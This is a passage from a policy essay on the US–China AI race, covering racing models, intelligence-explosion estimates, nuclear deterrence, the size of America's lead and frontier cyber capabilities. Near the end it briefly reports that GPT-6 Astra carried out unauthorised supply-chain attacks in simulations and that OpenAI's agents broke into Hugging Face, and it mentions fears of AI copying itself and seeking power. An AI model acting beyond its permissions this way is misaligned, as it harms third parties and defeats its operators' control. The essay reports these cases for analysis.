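Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Returns earned before then can make restraint rational, but only if a country earns more per round when both hold back than when it races alone. With c at 5, racing alone is worth 7 more than mutual restraint when AGI arrives. To make up for this, restraint must bring in about 0.8 more per round if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, and 7 more if it is 50 percent. This is hard to achieve, because a country that races will probably earn more from better products in the meantime.

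The threat of retaliation works better. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. If c is still 5 and we ignore interim returns, a country can expect 70 if both keep holding back. A country that cheats gets 77 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, the rival starts racing too, and the cheat can expect only 65. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of AGI in a single round is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. So even countries in a prisoner's dilemma can restrain each other if AGI is unlikely to arrive before the victim of cheating responds.

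A round is in effect the time a cheating state has before its rival notices and reacts. A secret programme lengthens that time and makes cheating more attractive, which is what Aschenbrenner fears about a treaty made during a close race. Restraint may also weaken as AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but if it rises, the threat of retaliation could fail near the end, when restraint matters most. A government that expected this would have a reason to cheat earlier.

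*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar results with a model in which two firms watch each other continuously and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, only restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

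Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about profit, so players can show restraint without being public-spirited, but only if a disaster would ruin both of them and both know it.

### Cutting corners by degrees

A state can also cut its precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team in the model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

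A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would gain nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it would take no risk.

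This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead allows caution, but lower enmity allows it too. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the same lead of 0.2 allows twice as much safety. If a policy lengthened the American lead but made the two countries more hostile, the added hostility could cancel the benefit of the longer lead.

Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. If teams have maximum enmity, don't know any team's capability, including their own, and have capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. This is a reason not to treat the race as a contest between only two countries, especially if several companies in each are also racing one another.

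### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals whose capabilities may lie anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither knows even its own capability, a 33 percent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk if each also knows the other's. The risk is highest in the last case because the leader gambles whenever the race is close. When capabilities are secret, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which happens less often than a close race.

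That result assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so a state that is behind sometimes wins. Races are generally more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, because a state can then greatly improve its chance of winning by being slightly less cautious.

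Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know how close the race is. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. When small leads are decisive, the cut in precautions is the stronger effect, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy. When luck matters more, the drop in competition is stronger and openness is safer.

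Two Cold War races illustrate this theory. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check the claim, believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of each side's progress would probably have calmed that race, but it sped up the space race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. The examples fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and much of the missile race involved building more of a known weapon rather than inventing a new one.

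A long lead may not be safe if the laggard is desperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races for risky technology, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using the technology. But a wider gap increases the risk between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model. An American lead might therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese ones more reckless.

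The finding that a race is safer when rivals don't know each other's position seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, who want firms to be more open about their capabilities. But in the models from Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's teams, each side chooses only once, so it can use knowledge of its rival's position only to decide how much risk to take. When players can respond to each other over time, openness also lets them notice cheating and retaliate. States that want an agreement therefore need openness, but if the talks fail, each may have learned that the race is close, which could encourage it to take more risk.

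### What the models cannot settle

The numbers in all of these models have to be estimated separately. The value of A − B depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do with it. If the second country could copy AGI cheaply, B might be 90 instead of 40, and the threshold in the RAND example would fall from 12 to 2. A modest risk would then make restraint worthwhile. If the second country could end up better off by avoiding the first one's mistakes, racing would have no benefit.

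The value of x depends on how much time a country saves by cutting corners. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents might cause a public backlash and slow the racer down. The value of c depends on how much danger racing adds to AI development, and experts disagree widely about this.

The two governments may also disagree about c. Suppose Washington puts it at 5 and Beijing puts it at 20. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, which would have preferred mutual restraint, will race in response. One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race. By its own estimate, Washington ends up with 65 instead of 70, so it would still gain from an agreement that both sides could enforce.

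Most of these models also treat a state as a single player with one set of interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, while Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that nations contain many players with their own games. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a visible lead now to a safer country later. A company that gains much of A but bears little of c will want to race even when the nation as a whole should hold back. To keep a promise of restraint, a government would then have to restrain its own companies as well as watch its rival.

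## Would the first country to build superintelligence dominate the others?

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also undermined nuclear deterrence. The leap would have to be rapid because rivals could match gradual gains with their own AI projects. Undermining deterrence would mean that even a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a country might leap far ahead in technology and still be unable to disarm its rival.

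### How a short lead could become a wide gap

Advocates of racing expect the leap to begin with an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes this as the growth of a workforce, since each improvement in AI in effect gives a company more researchers. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

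The AI workforce could be huge. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI that matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's models.

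More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Economists describe the balance between added research effort and the growing difficulty of discoveries with a number r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, studied the history of three areas of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

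If S is the quality of AI software, the model gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (r is λ divided by β.) The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of S then makes progress about 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, progress will be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks.

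By the same figures, if a rival follows the same path 4.5 months behind, the leader's software is twice as good at the start. After 17 months, the leader has doubled its software's quality nine times and the rival only about five times, so the leader's software is roughly 30 times as good. With equal computing power, the leader could run 30 times as many AI researchers. But the rival is still only 4.5 months behind and will reach the leader's present level in that time unless something stops it, so the leader would have to use its advantage within those months.

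Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being first would be enough to dominate. On an imaginary scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, no single level would bring victory to whoever reached it first, and a follower could keep the gap small by copying or stealing the leader's models.

### How far AI has sped up AI research

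AI developers report that AI took over a large share of their research in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely do research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper.

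These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but the remaining work limits how much a company speeds up. Suppose AI did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The project would still take a fifth as long as before, and longer if it had to wait for training runs, which can last three months or more. Today's systems also make mistakes that people have to fix. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

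An intelligence explosion would require AI to keep accelerating progress even if companies added no more people or computing power. AI can help researchers without meeting this condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study when it would be met by multiplying together the strengths of the links in each feedback loop. For example, if a 1 percent improvement in AI raised research output by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more research output improved AI by 0.5 percent, each trip around the loop would pass on only a quarter of the gain, and the effect would die out. Their rough calculation suggests that the real loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration, but are getting stronger. Two of these researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in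 very different senses. A claim that it has begun may therefore be little evidence of whether an explosion is close.

The calculation that progress could become ten times as fast also rests on uncertain estimates. In two of Ho and Whitfill's three research areas, the 90 percent range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. And if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the models, as some researchers fear, an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible.

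*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can race towards infinity only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without this, but a round that includes months of training is far from instant. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line, because adding more AI agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition.

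Other forecasters expect the change soon. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to the title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The evidence from 2026 makes a sudden leap in software a serious possibility. It is much weaker evidence for a leap in weapons, because AI could become very good at AI research without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their models.

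### From better software to weapons in the field

Aschenbrenner expects the gap in software to give the leader better weapons, better intelligence about its enemies and far more industrial output. But somebody has to build what the AI designs, and Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones need minerals, components, energy, factories, engineers, supply chains and organised military units. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if an AI had a brilliant plan for drone swarms, people and organisations that want different things would still have to make thousands of small decisions about producing the drones and thousands more about using them.

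New weapons also need testing. An AI researcher can quickly change some code, see the result and try again, but Chan and colleagues expect other sciences to depend more on slow and costly experiments. They add that supply chains for specialised materials take time to build.

These delays affect the follower too, so the lead stays the same length but gives less military advantage. Suppose a new generation of weapons takes five years to develop, test, buy and learn to use. A lead of 4.5 months is then less than a tenth of a generation. If superintelligence cut the five years to one month, the same lead would be more than four generations. A short lead in superintelligence would therefore become a lead of decades in weapons, as Aschenbrenner claims, only if factories and armed forces sped up enormously, as well as laboratories.

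Some researchers do expect AI to transform the physical economy. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other research sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, because advances in each sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. But six years is much longer than the lead in the example, and a rival a few months behind could also be growing quickly by then.

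Cyber operations are the main exception to these delays because they need little new hardware. Chan and colleagues write that a modest military lead could become decisive in cyberspace. They also note that AI could strengthen digital defences as quickly as attacks, so a lead would matter most against a country that had not prepared.

### What it would take to defeat nuclear deterrence

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon illustrates this with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. The United States has thousands more warheads and far stronger conventional forces, but it cannot safely invade, and more economic growth would not change that. To escape this constraint, a country with superintelligence would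 have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or disable the systems that command them.

Destroying them would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons and hitting them all at nearly the same time. Fearon thinks too many steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. In a hypothetical attack on 200 targets, with a 99 percent chance of destroying each independently of the rest, the chance that at least one survives is 87 percent. If the chance of destroying each target is 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one survives is still 18 percent.

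The defender can make the task harder by using decoys and moving its weapons at random. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Edward Geist, whose book Fearon draws on, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for such an attack may be too hard even for quantum computers.

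Missile defence would have to be nearly perfect, since a single warhead can destroy a city. Fearon expects an opponent to respond with more decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. The opponent could also avoid missiles by smuggling small bombs into the defending country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each missile, but they would not stop a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

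A cyberattack on the command systems would need less hardware. Fearon proposes isolating those systems from outside networks and protecting essential messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its rival recovered. Sabotaging the weapons could disable them for longer, but the attacker would again have to reach almost all of them.

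Fearon offers no defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He regards reliable mind control as fanciful, but a superintelligence would not need to control everyone, and Chan and colleagues worry about targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. His argument also assumes that the defender has time to respond, but a sudden leap in AI could leave too little time to hide more weapons or rebuild a command system. Even so, the defender starts with an advantage, because submarines, mobile launchers and isolated networks already exist, while the attacker would have to invent and build much of what it needs.

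The attacker's leaders would also have to trust the plan. A U.S. president would have to risk the destruction of American cities based on a forecast that nobody could check. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no real examples to learn from.

Fearon claims only that superintelligence is unlikely to defeat deterrence, and these arguments do not prove that it couldn't. Advocates can always reply that an intelligence far beyond ours might find a method we cannot imagine. Fearon answers that if we assume such godlike powers, racing makes no sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even our own leaders with them. The reasonable response would be to stop anyone from building the system.

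### What a leader would gain with deterrence intact

Superintelligence could still help a country fight wars that do not threaten a nuclear rival's survival. Fearon compares its likely effect to that of drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. If China gained much better targeting first, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could find every flaw in its own networks and shut down its enemy's communications would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

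Fearon expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, since attackers must cross open ground, where better sensors make them easier to hit. Even before then, a nuclear state that was losing could raise the risk of nuclear war instead of surrendering. He compares such a conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker.

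Fearon's argument applies much less to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons of their own. Unless a nuclear ally was willing to defend them, a country with far better weapons might be able to conquer or coerce them. The first country to build superintelligence could therefore dominate much of the world without dominating the United States, China or Russia.

### When the advantage would be decisive

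A nuclear power would need more than an intelligence explosion in software to dominate another. It would also have to speed up production, testing and military training so much that a lead of months put it several generations of weapons ahead. It would then have to eliminate nearly all of its rival's means of nuclear retaliation before the rival adapted or caught up, and be confident enough of success to try. It would have to keep control of its own AI throughout.

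The assumption about retaliation is the weakest of these, because the defender needs only a few surviving weapons and has many ways to protect or deliver them. If that assumption is wrong, A − B in the RAND model is still positive, but for the United States and China it reflects better intelligence, stronger cyber operations and an edge in regional wars. If production also fails to speed up, much of this advantage shrinks to what a country can do with software and existing weapons. The value of coming first then depends heavily on how many months pass before the other country has comparable AI.

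## How long does a lead last, and what security has it bought so far?

The American lead in AI was about four to eight months in 2026, depending on who measured it and how. Most estimates compare closed models, whose parameters are private, with open-weight ones, because the best American models are closed and the best open-weight models are Chinese. This comparison would understate China's position if Chinese companies had much stronger closed models, but published scores give little sign of that. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max was released in April 2026 on the same day as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower.

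### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind across five fields, from mathematics to software. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a smaller lag for that model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from October for its successor.

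| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 |

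Estimates of the lead differ partly because they count from different releases. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, which was above GPT-5's score of 150 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. Kimi was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, or five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's.

Epoch looks for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than the best open-weight model of the day. Its standard is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations with resampled test results. Requiring the higher score outright would raise the average lag for early 2026 from four months to six.

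The measured lead depends even more on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests, it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 96. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

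Developers can tune their models to published tests, and strong models get similar scores near the top of easy ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests can overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

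Tests can't include models that developers keep secret, so the lead inside American laboratories may be longer than the public one. Tests also usually don't account for price. At advertised rates, one attempt at AISI's longest cyber exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When a weaker model is that cheap, a user can make many more attempts for the same money.

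A month's lead is also worth more when progress is fast. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capability, measured by the length of task a model can complete alone, was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models beat even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the older rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival can, and at the newer rate, 2.4 times as long. The capability gap can therefore grow even if the lead in months stays the same or shrinks a little.

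### How a lead leaks

Followers catch up partly by doing their own research and partly by learning from the leader. A published paper, or even a working product, can show them which approaches to try, as OpenAI's o1 did for DeepSeek.

When a developer releases a model's weights, followers get the whole model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tested it on its own servers. Chinese developers can do the same with the open-weight models that OpenAI, Google and Meta have released. AISI stresses that a developer cannot undo such a release. Once people have copies, the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model, block anyone or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

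A competitor can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The accusation does not establish how much Moonshot gained. The article suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, did poorly on cyber tasks. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many such requests, leaving a copier few good answers to learn from.

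Staff who change employers take know-how with them, and some also take files. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building a business in China. Those secrets would help a company train its own models, whereas stealing a finished model would let the thief skip the training and immediately eliminate the lead in that model.

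Developers can close some of these channels by keeping a model to themselves or sharing it with only a few partners, but they then lose sales, and the country loses much of the model's benefit.

### What export controls have done

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Estimates of training computation suggest that a shortage of chips does limit Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation for a model that came out eight months later. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been.

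Critics of the controls can cite the same numbers. If CAISI is right that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, DeepSeek matched an American flagship model within eight months, using a fraction of the computation. Followers usually save effort because they know what works, and scarce chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to use less computation. After more than three years of controls, Chinese models were still only months behind, and the gap had narrowed on AISI's cyber tests.

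Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls. China might have caught up, or its companies might have spent more to reach the same position. The evidence fits the view that controls slow Chinese developers, but it does not support the hope that they will produce the two-year lead in Aschenbrenner's example of a safe pause.

The controls may matter more for running models than for training them. American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so they could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model that cost the same to run. Estimates of the lead in months leave out this advantage. It would become very important if AI took over AI research, because the number of automated researchers would depend on computing power. The sale of H200 chips to China therefore puts this advantage at risk, as well as a month or two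 of the lead in model quality.

### A head start in cyber security

Cyber security is the best case so far for judging how much a lead of a few months matters, since attackers and defenders can use a better model almost immediately. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

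Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was an easy target because no defenders fought back and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that the test could not show whether it would defeat good defences.

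Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access and up to $100 million in credits to organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The partners included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon Web Services.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. It also cites Palo Alto Networks' claim that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

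Some of this rise may reflect money and attention more than a better model. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview was about 7 months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks. But Epoch suspects older models could have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. In curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

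The lead probably made widely used software safer, though the figures measure flaws found, not attacks prevented. The benefit extended well beyond the United States, because a repaired browser also protects its users in China.

### How soon others caught up

OpenAI, another American company, came close to Mythos Preview within weeks with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on AISI's expert tasks, scoring 71.4 percent to Mythos Preview's 68.6. In AISI's tests, it also finished the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Epoch points out that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to separate the two. The version that Glasswing partners received was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. That version also completed AISI's second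 simulation, which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

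Kimi K3 was therefore far less reliable, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of working, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would be much harder on a defended network, since each failure could alert the defenders. Still, the period when only a few American companies had a model that could finish this exercise lasted about three months.

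AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, but how much it helps depends on how quickly they act. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Faster delivery and installation of updates would solve this problem, but a better model for finding flaws would not.

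Defenders can also get a lot from a model that is months behind the frontier. Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. After trials in its own cyber defence, the UK government warns in *When AI leaves the lab* that a high test score does not necessarily mean a model will do well in practical work.

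A stronger model helps its owner only if it does what the owner wants. AISI reported on 28 September that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. If a government used such a model against an enemy's network, the model might also attack a third party's.

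### Armed forces and intelligence services

Less is public about military use, but in the best-documented American case, the gains came more from adoption than from frontier models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage, and American forces used its software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported that year that about 20 people in an army corps using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

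The corps achieved this through years of practice, with soldiers and software engineers improving the system together. Most of the gain came from combining image recognition and scattered data in one working system, and a slightly better chatbot would have added little. An exercise is also weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy that jams communications and hides its forces.

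In 2024, Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They built it on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which was by then well behind the frontier. Their paper shows that military researchers thought an old American model was worth adapting, but it does not show that Chinese units use the tool.

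Intelligence services may gain more from the newest models, but they do not always need one from their own country. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The American lead did not keep the capability from China, since the attackers could use an American product. Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts, which it could not have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

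Armed forces adopt AI so slowly that the country with better models can still have older technology in service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American army takes 18 months to adopt a new model and the Chinese army takes six, while Chinese models trail American ones by eight months. The American army is then using 18-month-old technology. The Chinese army is using a six-month-old Chinese model, which is as good as a 14-month-old American one, so it is four months ahead in the field. Public evidence does not settle which army adopts AI faster, but Kahl and Mitre's complaints about slow American buying suggest that Washington could gain more by speeding up procurement than by adding a month to its lead.

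## Is China racing for the same goal?

The value of an American lead also depends on what China wants from AI. If its government is trying to build superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals, coming second could be disastrous. If it mainly wants better factories and hospitals, Washington can proceed more carefully. Chinese companies may want something different from their government, and either could change its goals.

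### What the Chinese government wants

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI+", a programme to bring AI into industry, science, public services and government. The guidelines aim for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, but set no target for AGI.

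The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme. Yang Jianlei (2026), who quotes the plan in the Communist Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, calls AI a new "production tool". He thinks global competition is shifting from the size of models to their practical use, which suits a country with so many factories. But he also wants China to stop following other countries' breakthroughs and start leading. His essay is not state policy, though a Party journal is unlikely to have printed it if it contradicted the plan.

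Chinese regulators also treat loss of control as a real possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an official safety framework from September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". These warnings show that officials have thought about very advanced AI, but they don't show that officials want to build it first.

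There is also evidence that the government wants AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, so the statement is less clear than its English translation suggests.

The state has spent heavily as well. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. A country that wanted AI in every factory would need chips too, so the spending fits either goal. Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence of which goal it has. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed them to buy. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let the purchases go ahead,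 though one preparing for a long race might accept a delay to build up its own suppliers.

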